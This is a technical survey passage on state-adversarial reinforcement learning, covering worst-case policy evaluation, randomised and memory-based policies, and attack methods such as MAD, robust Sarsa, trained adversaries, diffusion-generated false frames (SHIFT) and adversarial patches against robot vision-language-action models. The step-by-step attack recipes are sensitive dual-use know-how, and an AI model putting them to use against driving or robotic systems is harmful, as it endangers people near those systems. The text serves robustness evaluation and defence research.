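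Zhang and colleagues assume that ν is a fixed function of the current state, so the adversary doesn't randomise, change its rule over time or use the past. Many attacks on trained networks fit this description because the network's weights no longer change, so the attack computes the same false observation whenever the same state recurs.

The assumption excludes some of the adversaries described earlier. An adversary with one budget for the whole run must remember how much it has used, one whose error can change only gradually must remember its last error, and one that shows the victim a simulated run must remember the simulation's current state.

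Against a memoryless policy, an adversary limited only by $B(s)$ can do as well with a fixed rule as with any other strategy, because it faces an ordinary MDP of its own. If the policy has memory, a fixed rule can do much worse than other strategies. Suppose the true state stays the same for a while, and the policy makes a mistake only when two successive observations differ. A fixed rule produces the same observation every time and never causes the mistake, but an adversary that alternates between two observations does.

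### Evaluating a fixed policy

If the policy and the adversary are both fixed, $\pi(a|\nu(s))$ is just another memoryless policy that acts on the true state. The ordinary Bellman equation therefore holds with this combined policy in place of $\pi(a|s)$. For the worst adversary, Zhang and colleagues add a minimum over the permitted reports:

$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\beta\tilde V_\pi(s')\right].$$

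We can solve this equation by starting with any guess for $\tilde V_\pi$, inserting it on the right, and using the result as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the right-hand sides for any single report differ by at most $\beta d$, because the guess enters only as an average multiplied by β. Taking the minimum over reports can't increase this bound. Each iteration therefore multiplies the error by at most β, and the guesses converge to a unique solution. Reducing the error tenfold takes at most 22 iterations at β = 0.9 and about 230 at β = 0.99.

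In the two-state example, a policy that always chooses action 1 earns 1 on the first step if it starts in the first state and 0 if it starts in the second. After that it earns an average of 0.5 per step. Starting from zero, the sweeps give values of 1 and 0 for the two states, then 1.45 and 0.45, then 1.855 and 0.855, and eventually 5.5 and 4.5.

The minimising reports also define an adversary that is worst in every state at once. It never has to accept a weaker attack in one state to make a stronger one in another, although the policy does face trade-offs between states.

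### Why a policy may need to act at random

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Zhang and colleagues prove that this fails in an SA-MDP, using the three-state example mentioned earlier. The policy can stay in its current state or move on, from S1 to S2, S2 to S3 and S3 to S1. It earns 1 for moving out of S1 and 1 for staying in S2 or S3. The adversary may report any state, and β = 0.99. Under the worst adversary, the returns from each starting state are:

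| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move in S1, stay elsewhere (best without an adversary) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Stay or move with even odds | 50 | 50 | 50 |

(The list of transitions in the paper's appendix swaps the two actions in S2 and gives the wrong destination for staying in S3. The values in the table are the paper's own and follow from the version described here.)

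In the two-state example, a coin flip earns 5 from either state. If a deterministic policy stays after one report and moves after the other, the adversary can always trigger the wrong action, and the policy earns nothing. The other two deterministic policies ignore their observations, and each earns less than 5 from at least one state.

If only the average over the two starting states matters, a constant action also earns 5, so the coin flip has no advantage. In other problems, randomness helps even on average. Suppose a policy sees one report and earns 1 if it names the true state, which is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The adversary can report 1 or 2 in state 1, 2 or 3 in state 2, and 3 or 1 in state 3. A deterministic policy is sure to be right in a state only if it names that state after both possible reports. Any two states share a report, so the policy can do this for at most one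 state, and its worst-case average is at most 1/3. A policy that picks at random between the two states that could have produced the report averages 1/2.

### No policy need be best in every state

For the two-state example, let $l$ and $h$ be the lower and higher of a memoryless policy's two probabilities of choosing action 1, one for each report. In state 1, the adversary sends the report that makes action 1 less likely, so the expected reward is $l$. In state 2, it sends the other report, and the expected reward is $1-h$. The returns are

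$$\tilde V(1)=l+4.5\,(1-h+l),\qquad \tilde V(2)=1-h+4.5\,(1-h+l).$$

The values of the two states add up to $10(1-h+l)$, which is at most 10. Always choosing action 1 earns 5.5 from state 1 and 4.5 from state 2, and always choosing action 2 does the reverse. A policy that was best in both states would have to earn 5.5 from each, for a total of 11, so no such policy exists.

In the three-state example, a best policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, as "always stay" does. It would therefore have to stay after every report the adversary could send in those states, including a report of S1. But then it would never leave S1 and would earn nothing from there, while a coin flip earns 50.

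A policy's response to an observation has to serve every true state in which the adversary could send that observation. This difficulty doesn't arise if the adversary instead changes the transition probabilities and the policy sees the true state, because the policy can then choose its action in each state separately. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that this second kind of problem has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless.

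Some later work still seeks a policy that is best from every starting state. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), for example, describes the ideal policy as a Stackelberg equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the policy commits first and is optimal from any initial state against an adversary that adapts to it, but no such equilibrium exists in the two-state example.

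### Bounding the loss from an attack

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much a given policy can lose. The bound uses the total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a policy steers left with probability 0.7 after the true observation and 0.6 after a false one, and otherwise steers right, the distance is 0.1. The bound is

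$$\max_s\left[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\right]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

If the distance is at most δ, the attack changes the policy's action with probability at most δ at each step. One changed action can put the system in a bad state for the rest of the run, which reduces the total reward by up to about $1/(1-\beta)$. The adversary also has about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps to cause such a change before discounting makes the damage small. Multiplying these two factors gives the square in the formula.

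For rewards of at most 1, α is 182 at β = 0.9 and 19,802 at β = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10 at β = 0.9 or 100 at β = 0.99, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.055 or 0.005, respectively.

The bound can also be far from the true loss. In the two-state example, suppose a policy matches its observation with probability 0.6. It earns 6 without an adversary and 4 with one, so it loses 2. The distance between its action distributions under the two observations is 0.2, so the bound allows a loss of 36.4. The bound is this loose because it must also hold for systems in which one wrong action does lasting damage, whereas actions in this example don't affect later states.

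The printed constant α is slightly too small if rewards can be negative, because the proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$ from one term. Restoring the factor gives α = $2/(1-\beta)^2$ for rewards between −1 and 1, which is 200 at β = 0.9 and 20,000 at β = 0.99. Suppose a car earns 1 per step on the road, and −1 on the step when it leaves and on every step after that. If an attack makes it leave with probability 0.001 per step, the loss at β = 0.9 is 0.198, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.182. For rewards between 0 and 1, a constant of $1/(1-\beta)^2$ is enough, so the printed values are large enough.

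The bound is more useful for guiding training, where it motivates regularisers that penalise changes in the policy's action distribution caused by observation errors.

### When the ordinary optimal policy is enough

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that only a few unusual states prevent a best policy from existing. It assumes that no permitted error changes which action is optimal. Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy acts optimally whatever the adversary reports, so it keeps its full return under attack, and no policy can do better. This policy is also deterministic and memoryless. The two-state example violates the assumption in both states.

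Li and colleagues prove that if the best achievable return varies continuously with the state for each action (except on a negligible set), nearly all violations occur within ε of a state where two actions tie. They argue that ties are very rare in complex tasks, but the system can still visit these rare states most often. Suppose a car can only steer left or right at a fixed rate. The best action changes in the middle of the lane, and a good policy keeps the car near there, so a GPS error of 10 centimetres can easily put the measured position on the side where the other action is best.

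When two actions are almost equally good, choosing the worse one loses little reward. The ordinary optimal policy may therefore do well under small errors even where Li and colleagues' assumption fails, although this is weaker than the guarantee they prove.

### Averaging over starting states

Another way to get a well-defined optimum is to fix the probabilities of the starting states and maximise the average worst-case return:

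$$\max_\pi\sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)\,\tilde V_\pi(s_0).$$

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, propose maximising the worst-case return averaged over starting states. They study teams of agents, each with its own observation adversary. With one agent, the problem is an SA-MDP. They prove that a maximising policy exists if there are finitely many states and actions. The proof uses the fact that the average worst-case return changes continuously with the policy's action probabilities, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum. The same adversary is worst in every state, so it makes no difference whether the adversary minimises the return from each starting state or only the average.

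If the two-state system starts in state 1 with probability 0.6, always choosing action 1 is optimal and yields an expected return of $0.6\times5.5+0.4\times4.5=5.1$. If both starting states are equally likely, every policy that ignores its observations yields 5. These weights describe only where a run starts, and a designer who misjudges them may choose a policy that does badly from a common starting state.

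Han and colleagues also trained policies for this objective. Against trained adversaries, these policies scored higher than the standard methods in all four test tasks. However, Han and colleagues used adversaries from the training of their own policies rather than searching for the worst attack on each method.

### Policies with memory

Zhang and colleagues suggested that policies with memory might help. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) supports this with a gridworld example in which the adversary can report any neighbouring cell. A memoryless policy that is optimal without an adversary repeatedly runs into traps. The policy is a table of actions, so neural network error did not cause the failure. A policy with memory still reaches the target under the same adversary. But the solver treated that adversary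 as fixed, which makes the problem a POMDP, and a new adversary could adapt to the new policy.

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher et al., 2026) proves that there may be no policy that is best in every state, even when policies can use memory. The proof uses the three-state example again. A best policy would have to earn something from S1 even when the adversary reports the truth, so after some number of reports of S1 it must move with positive probability. If the system instead starts in S3 and the adversary reports S1 at every step, the policy receives the same history. It therefore stays for the same number of steps and then may move, which lowers its reward. Its return from S3 is therefore below 100, and "always stay" does better from that state.

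The two-state example gives a shorter proof. If the adversary always reports state 1, the observations contain no information. Even a policy with memory can't choose a first action that is certain to match both possible starting states, and it earns half a point per step on average after that. The two returns again add up to at most 10.

Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that, for fixed starting probabilities, the game in which both sides have memory has a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. A policy is part of such an equilibrium exactly when it has the highest worst-case return. For finitely many steps, the proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. It extends to infinitely many steps because discounting makes rewards in the distant future negligible.

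They tested how much memory matters in a short version of the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The game lasted 12 decisions and began from one of two similar screens, which the adversary could make the agent confuse. (From a single known screen, a fixed sequence of actions was optimal, so the adversary had no effect.)

| Setting | Value of the game |
| --- | --- |
| No adversary | 0.857 |
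| Adversary, both sides with memory | 0.817 |
| Adversary, both sides without memory (approximate) | 0.759 |

By these figures, memory recovered about 59% of what the attack had cost.

In a smaller example, Kaplowitz and colleagues found the opposite. The value was 0.25 when neither side had memory and 0 when both did, and they conclude that the agent is worse off against an adversary with memory. This is not a reason to prefer memoryless policies, because a policy can always ignore its memory. If the best policy with memory can guarantee only 0 against an adversary with memory, no memoryless policy can guarantee more. The value of 0.25 depends on the adversary being unable to react to the agent's first action.

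### Solving the game with hidden information

The game with memory is a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which the adversary sees everything and the agent sees only the reports and its own actions. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar model for an attacker who can alter states, observations, actions and rewards. In that model, the victim commits to a policy, the attacker chooses its best response, and the best defence generally needs memory.

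McMahan and colleagues show that computing an optimal attack is much easier than computing an optimal defence. The best attack on a given policy can be computed in polynomial time (assuming finitely many possible rewards if the attacker can alter them). If the attacker can alter observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, including when both sides are restricted to memoryless policies. This is because the defender faces a POMDP even when the attack is fixed, and approximating the solution of a POMDP is NP-hard. If the agent sees the true state, the attacker can't alter what it sees, and the attacker's goal is to minimise the return, an optimal defence against the other attacks can be computed in polynomial time.

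A particular problem may still have an easy defence. In McMahan and colleagues' test, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid with lava in some cells, and the attacker can act only in two corner regions. False observations cut the ordinary optimal policy's return from 3 to −100. A path between the regions still earns 3 because the attacker can't act on it.

To compute an equilibrium, Kaplowitz and colleagues adapt a solver for simultaneous-move games. They split each step of the SA-MDP into two half-steps. In the first, the adversary chooses its report while the agent has only a dummy action, and in the second the roles are reversed. Each half-step has a discount factor of $\sqrt\beta$, and the solver divides the rewards by $\sqrt\beta$ because they arrive half a step late. Every pair of strategies then has the same return as in the original problem.

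The solver works with beliefs, which are probability distributions over the true state. For a fixed policy, the worst-case return is a weighted average of the returns from each starting state, so it is linear in the starting probabilities. The best achievable return is the maximum of these linear functions and is therefore convex. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023) likewise notes this convexity for one-sided games. In the two-state example, if the system starts in state 1 with probability $b$, the best return is

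$$V^*(b)=4.5+\max(b,\,1-b).$$

This is 5.5 when the starting state is certain and 5 when it is a coin toss.

Convexity lets the solver bound the return from above and below at beliefs it has not yet examined. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) explains that the method repeatedly solves single stages of the game by linear programming to tighten both bounds. It stops when the gap at the starting belief is small enough, so the maximum error of the answer is known.

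The number of possible histories limits this approach. On randomly generated games, Kaplowitz and colleagues' solver took 0.08 seconds for 4 steps, 1.5 seconds for 6, 52 seconds for 8 and about 2,200 seconds for 10. On Freeway, it took only 2 seconds for 12 steps, because merging equivalent situations left few distinct histories.

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, object that equilibrium methods assume an adversary is always present, which can make the policy too cautious. They instead estimate the true state with a belief that accounts for how an adversary might choose its reports, and train the policy to balance its ordinary return against the loss from an attack. This belief depends on a guess about the adversary's rule, which may be wrong. In the two-state example, a policy that assumes every report is false and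 reverses it earns 10 if the reports are false, but 0 if the adversary tells the truth.

### Comparison with the output-feedback game

| | Linear H-infinity output feedback | SA-MDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | A filter with as many variables as the system | None in the original model; the whole history in later versions |
| Randomisation | Not needed | Sometimes needed |
| Budget | A penalty of γ² per unit of energy | A cap, with no penalty inside it |
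| Convexity | Cost convex in the control; score concave in the state under the coupling condition | Best return with memory convex in the belief; return not generally concave in a memoryless policy's probabilities |
| Solved exactly | A controller for any γ above γ* | The worst case of a fixed memoryless policy, for finitely many states |

An H-infinity controller can update its information state without knowing the adversary's strategy. A belief about the true state is harder to maintain, because updating it with Bayes' rule requires the probabilities of the altered observations, which depend on that strategy.

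**Randomisation.** In the earlier control example with $x=\pm1$ and cost $(x+u)^2$, the best action was $u=0$, which cost 1 in either state. If the controller could choose only $u=1$ or $u=-1$, either choice would risk a cost of 4, while a fair coin flip between them would reduce the expected cost to 2. When the cost is convex in the action, the average of two actions is at least as good as a random choice between them. Many SA-MDPs have discrete actions, which can't be averaged.

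If an H-infinity designer asks for a γ below γ*, the design equations have no valid solution, which shows that the target is unachievable. In an SA-MDP with bounded rewards, the worst-case return is finite for every budget ε, so there is no similar sign that ε is too large.

**Convexity.** Suppose all observations look the same and a policy earns 1 for choosing the same action twice in a row. Always choosing left or always choosing right earns 1, but flipping a coin each time earns 1/2 on average. Mixing two good memoryless policies can therefore produce a worse one, and a training method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck at a poor solution. The linear H-infinity design avoids such a search because its two Riccati equations give the controller directly.

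In an SA-MDP with a finite table of states, the designer can compute a given policy's worst-case performance exactly but may be unable to find the best policy. A designer working on linear H-infinity control can do both. That advantage largely disappears for nonlinear systems, where the general solution requires a function of the whole information state. Most deep reinforcement learning problems have continuous states or use images as observations, so the designer can't check every state and every observation the adversary could report, and must estimate even a fixed policy's worst case.

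## Finding the worst observation adversary for a fixed policy

An evaluator estimates a trained policy's worst-case return by freezing the policy and searching for an observation adversary that lowers its return. The return under any permitted adversary is an upper limit on the worst-case return. If a policy earns 5,000 without an attack, 3,000 under one attack and 800 under another, its worst-case return is at most 800. An attack can show that a policy is fragile, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor, so a guarantee against every attack requires certification.

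The attacks that take the least computation require only the policy's network and target one action at a time. Stronger attacks also use estimates of future rewards, and the strongest are trained on many runs of the system.

### Attacks on a single action

Huang and co-workers' 2017 attack makes the policy less likely to choose its preferred action $a^*$. The attacker computes how the probability of $a^*$ depends on each number in the observation, then shifts every number by ε in the direction that lowers it:

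$$\hat s=s-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s\,\pi(a^*|s)\big).$$

Tiny shifts can have a large effect because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a policy sees four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and chooses between two actions. If a one-unit change in any of these numbers changes the log-odds of the preferred action by 0.01, shifting every pixel by 1/255 can lower the log-odds by 1.1, which cuts the action's probability from 60% to 33%. Later versions take several smaller steps and project the result back into the perturbation set $B(s)$ after each one.

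For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues proposed the maximal action difference (MAD) attack in 2020. It searches for the observation that changes the action most:

$$\hat s=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big).$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the policy's average action and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the random variation around it. If one joint command has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another has one of 1, the same change counts a hundred times as much for the first. The gradient is zero at the true observation, where the difference is smallest, so the search adds random noise to move away from that point.

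An attacker without access to the policy's network can train an imitator on recorded observations and actions, attack the imitator, and feed the resulting observations to the real policy. Inkawhich and co-workers introduced this "snooping" attack in 2019. In tests that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, it did about as much damage as MAD to ordinary policies for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but much less to those for Ant, a four-legged robot.

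None of these attacks accounts for the consequences of the action. A small steering error beside a cliff may do far more harm than a large one on an empty road.

### Attacks through a critic

A critic is a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Pattanaik and co-workers used a critic in 2018 to look for observations that cause low-value actions. In the corrected form that Zhang and colleagues give, the attacker repeatedly updates the false observation by

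$$\hat s_{k+1}=\mathrm{proj}_{B(s)}\Big[\hat s_k-\eta\,\nabla_{\hat s_k}Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s_k)\big)\Big],$$

where η is the step size. The true state $s$ stays fixed inside $Q$, because the action will take effect there. The original version replaced it with $\hat s_k$, which rewards the attacker for finding an observation that looks like a bad state.

The same confusion arises with PPO, whose critic estimates only the value $V(s)$ of a state. Suppose a car is 1.4 metres right of the middle of the road, the edge is at 1.5 metres, and the attacker can shift the reading by 0.2 metres. A reading of 1.6 has the lowest value because the car appears to have left the road, but it makes the car steer back harder. The harmful reading is 1.2, which makes the car steer back less.

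A poorly trained critic also gives the attack a bad direction. On one Walker2d policy with a normal return of 4,620, the critic attack lowered the return to 4,589, while random noise lowered it to 4,480. An evaluator who used only the critic attack would have concluded that the policy was almost perfectly robust.

Zhang and colleagues therefore train a new critic for the frozen policy. Their robust Sarsa (RS) attack is named after a standard method for learning $Q$ from successive states, actions and rewards. It minimises

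$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\beta Q(s'_i,a'_i)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2.$$

The first sum makes each estimate agree with the next reward plus the discounted next estimate. The second penalises abrupt changes in $Q$ when the action changes slightly, because such changes are often errors in the network and would mislead the attack. The attacker then uses this critic in the update above. The same Walker2d policy's reward was 4,469 under MAD but only 914 under RS.

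### Training the adversary by reinforcement learning

An attack based on a critic of the unattacked policy can be weaker than the worst adversary, even if the critic is perfect. Suppose a car can take a valley road, which earns 3, or a mountain road, which earns 10 if the car makes the last bend and 0 if it doesn't. The unattacked policy takes the mountain road and makes the bend, but the adversary can reverse either decision. An attack chosen only for the effect of changing the current action sends the car to the valley, where it earns 3. The worst adversary leaves the first decision alone and attacks at the bend, so the car earns 0.

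In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) use small examples to prove that four kinds of attack can each fail to find the worst adversary: suppressing the best action, encouraging the worst one, minimising $Q$, and maximising the change in the action.

The adversary can plan ahead because, with the policy frozen, it faces an ordinary MDP. Its action is the false observation $\hat s$, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. The states and the discount factor stay the same. The transition probabilities average over the actions that the policy might take after seeing $\hat s$:

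$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

For a permitted observation, the adversary's reward is

$$\hat R(s,\hat s,s')=-\frac{\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)}.$$

The fraction is the policy's expected reward given that the system moved to $s'$. Suppose the policy takes action 1 with probability 0.4 and action 2 with probability 0.6 when the observation is $\hat s$. Action 1 leads to $s'$ with probability 0.5 and gives a reward of 4 when it does, while action 2 always leads to $s'$ and gives a reward of 1. The system moves to $s'$ with probability $0.4\times0.5+0.6=0.8$, and the adversary's reward for that transition is $-(0.8+0.6)/0.8=-1.75$.

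The adversary receives a large negative constant reward $C$ if it chooses $\hat s$ outside $B(s)$, so an optimal adversary never does this. For policy rewards between −1 and 1, any $C$ below $-(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ is low enough. This threshold is −199 at β = 0.99.

An optimal policy for this MDP is the worst adversary for the original policy. Zhang and colleagues turned this fact, which they had proved in 2020, into a practical attack. The adversary is a neural network, and training repeats these steps:

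1. The adversary receives the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation vector Δ.
2. The program projects $s+\Delta$ onto $B(s)$ to get $\hat s$. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each component of Δ to between −ε and ε.
3. The frozen policy receives $\hat s$ and acts, and the system returns the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
4. The program stores $(s,\Delta,-r,s')$.
5. After a batch of steps, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the adversary.

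The projection makes the constant $C$ unnecessary. The attacker needs many runs of the policy, with access to the true state and the reward, but doesn't need the policy's gradients or a model of the system. If the policy has memory, its next action depends on more than the current observation, so Zhang and colleagues give the adversary memory as well.

They trained adversaries with PPO against policies for four simulated robots. On Ant, an ordinary PPO policy earned 5,687 without an attack and 268 under the RS attack. On HalfCheetah, the returns were 7,117 and 489. The RS attack mostly made both robots stop moving. The learned adversary made them run backwards, which reduced the returns to −872 on Ant and −660 on HalfCheetah.

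Training an adversary doesn't always find the optimal attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked 28 policies with both a learned adversary and RS, and RS produced the lower average return on five of them. For this reason, they call the learned attack "optimal" in quotation marks.

### Choosing an action, then finding the observation

With image observations, the learned adversary has to choose thousands of pixel values at each step. Only the policy's resulting action matters, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions, so Sun and colleagues divide the attack between a "director" and an "actor". The director uses reinforcement learning to learn which way to push the policy's action probabilities. The actor, an optimisation routine, searches for the false observation that pushes them furthest in that direction.

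If the policy always takes its most probable action, the director simply names a target action $a$. The actor then maximises the margin by which the policy prefers it:

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(a|\hat s)-\max_{a'\ne a}\pi(a'|\hat s)\Big].$$

For continuous actions, the actor brings the policy's action as close as it can to the target.

When the policy is stochastic, the director can always push as far as possible in its chosen direction without weakening the attack. For given future returns, the expected return is an average of the actions' values, weighted by their probabilities. If moving the probabilities in one direction lowers this average, moving them further in the same direction lowers it more. At least one of the worst reachable sets of probabilities is therefore as far as the adversary can push in some direction. Sun and colleagues use this fact to prove that an optimal director,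 together with an exact actor, gives the worst adversary. In practice, their actor takes a single gradient step and the director may not finish learning, so the attack only approximates the worst adversary.

The director and actor gave the lowest average return in all 13 combinations of Atari game and learning algorithm tested. In Pong, a policy that normally won 21–0 still won by 20 points when the end-to-end adversary, which chose the pixels directly, attacked it. The director and actor, trained for the same number of steps, made it lose 21–0. In RoadRunner, the end-to-end adversary reduced the return from 46,278 to 43,615, and the director and actor reduced it to 0.

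The Pong budget was 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a twentieth of one brightness level. An ordinary 8-bit image can't represent such a small change, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers after the program converts the image. The test shows that the network is extremely sensitive, but it is weaker evidence of what someone could do to a camera.

For the robots, Sun and colleagues attacked the same ordinary PPO policies as Zhang and colleagues:

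| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | MAD | RS | End-to-end adversary | Director and actor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

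Dividing the task helped most on Ant, which has 111 state variables. On HalfCheetah, which has 17, the end-to-end adversary was stronger. The end-to-end adversary also needs less access to the policy, because the actor in the divided method uses the policy's gradients.

The robustly trained SA-PPO policy's return on Ant was 4,292 without an attack, 2,511 under the end-to-end adversary, and −1,296 under the director and actor.

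### Changing what an image shows

Pixel noise with a small budget rarely changes what an image shows. A street scene with a pedestrian still contains the pedestrian, and a defence that removes the noise can recover the scene. SHIFT, the November 2025 attack in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead generates a new image without the pedestrian. It has no ε budget and is designed to produce images that look realistic and fit a recent history.

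The attacker first trains a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise in steps. It learns from unattacked runs to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During the attack, two adjustments steer the image:

- The attacker shifts the image to lower $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$, the quantity that critic attacks minimise.
- An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary frames, reconstructs unusual images badly. The attacker shifts the image to reduce this reconstruction error.

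The diffusion model doesn't depend on the policy, so the attacker can reuse it against other policies for the same task. Each image takes about 0.2 seconds to generate, compared with 0.02 seconds for a pixel attack.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so most of the scene stays accurate. At a crosswalk, for example, it removes the pedestrians. SHIFT-I uses the false history that the policy has already seen. In the same example, it continues an imaginary run in which the car has already crossed. This run can drift far from the real one, so one reliable observation of the true state could reveal the attack.

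The experiments tested five published defences for deep Q-networks (DQNs) on four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN train the network to resist small errors, while DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models to recover the true state. The table gives the range of average returns across the five defences.

| Task | Undefended, no attack | SHIFT-O, every step | SHIFT-O, a quarter of steps | SHIFT-I, every step |
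| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21 | −21 to −14 | −21 to −9 | −21 to −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 10.2 to 22.0 | 20.8 to 31.0 | 10.6 to 20.2 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 3 to 20 | 24 to 80 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 120 to 1,100 | 920 to 4,300 | 0 to 260 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −375 to −116 | −38 to 65.4 | −337 to −302 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 0.9 to 20.8 | 6.7 to 22.8 | 0.6 to 6.2 |

No defence performed well across the tasks, but the paper's claim that SHIFT cuts returns by more than half is too broad. On Doom, for example, DMBP still earned 65.4 when SHIFT-O attacked a quarter of the steps. The main results give the unattacked return only for the undefended policy, so part of the drop could come from the defences lowering returns even without an attack.

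The direct comparison with pixel attacks uses DP-DQN playing Freeway. Its return was 28.5 under the strongest pixel-noise attack, which had a budget of 15 brightness levels. The return was 26.8 when the whole picture was shifted slightly, 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. SHIFT-I changed the policy's action on 51% of steps, while pixel-noise attacks changed it on at most about 10%.

SHIFT also works against PPO. On a simulated highway, DMBP kept a PPO policy's return at 16.8 under MAD, compared with 22.5 without an attack, but SHIFT-I reduced it to 2.5.

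Two detectors that looked for unusual changes between successive Freeway frames missed both versions of SHIFT. A detector for diffusion-generated images caught over 95% of ordinary generated frames but less than 5% of SHIFT's. Its classifier was trained on ordinary generated frames, so these tests don't show how well a detector trained on SHIFT's images would do.

SHIFT is not the worst adversary even among those limited to realistic images. On Freeway, SHIFT-I reduced DP-DQN's return to 10.6 when it steered every image towards a harmful action, but to 7.4 when it did so on only a quarter of the steps and continued the imaginary run on the others. An optimal attacker free to steer every image would do at least as much damage as one limited to a quarter of them. SHIFT falls short of this because its critic evaluates one action at a time, as if no attack followed.

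### Patches against robot policies that follow instructions

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are large robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Attacks on them in 2026 mostly use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that can completely change the part of the image it covers.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees only the beginning of a run. It uses the model's attention maps to find the image regions that matter most for the instruction, and places a patch there. It optimises the patch's pattern to disrupt how the model matches the instruction to an object and to make the robot's path more curved. The same patch then stays in every later frame. The attack substantially reduced task success in simulation and on real robots.

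In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a diffusion model makes the patch look natural, and the attacker tries to cause one chosen action whenever the patch is visible. One version uses the model's gradients, and another needs only its outputs. The attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) also needs only outputs, but its pattern is wrapped around a ball placed in the robot's workspace. The robot could also bump into the ball, so this isn't purely an observation attack.

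*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) studies whether such weaknesses carry over between robot policies with different designs, including some that predict how the scene will change. If they do, an attacker could prepare a patch without access to the robot's model.

Any large patch can cause failure by covering something the robot needs to see. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), which studies whether the harm lasts after the patch is gone, controls for this. It compares attacked runs with runs that have no adversarial pattern but match the attack in the amount of occlusion, the size of the action errors, or how persistently those errors keep the same direction. Without such controls, an evaluator can't tell how much of the damage comes from the optimised pattern.

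A fixed patch is also a much weaker adversary than one that can choose a new pattern for every frame, so a policy's success rate under the patch is only an upper limit on its success rate against an attacker who can alter that region of the camera feed.

### How an evaluation can mislead

An attack that works on one policy may fail on another trained for the same task. MAD reduced one ordinary Walker2d policy's return from 4,620 to 4,469, and another's from 4,472 to 2,869. The choice of attack can also change which of two policies scores higher. In Zhang and colleagues' Walker2d tests, SA-PPO scored 3,808 under RS, while a policy trained with a similar regulariser against a learned adversary scored 3,239. Under new learned adversaries, SA-PPO scored 2,908 and the other policy 3,663. Reporting each policy's lowest return across all the attacks avoids choosing an attack that favours one method.

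A learned adversary also needs tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries per policy with different learning rates and exploration settings, and reported the strongest. They likewise tried 30 critics for RS. If an evaluator tunes a new defence carefully but attacks it with only one adversary with default settings, the defence may look strong only because the adversary failed to learn. On Pong, for example, the end-to-end adversary learned so little that it barely improved on random noise.

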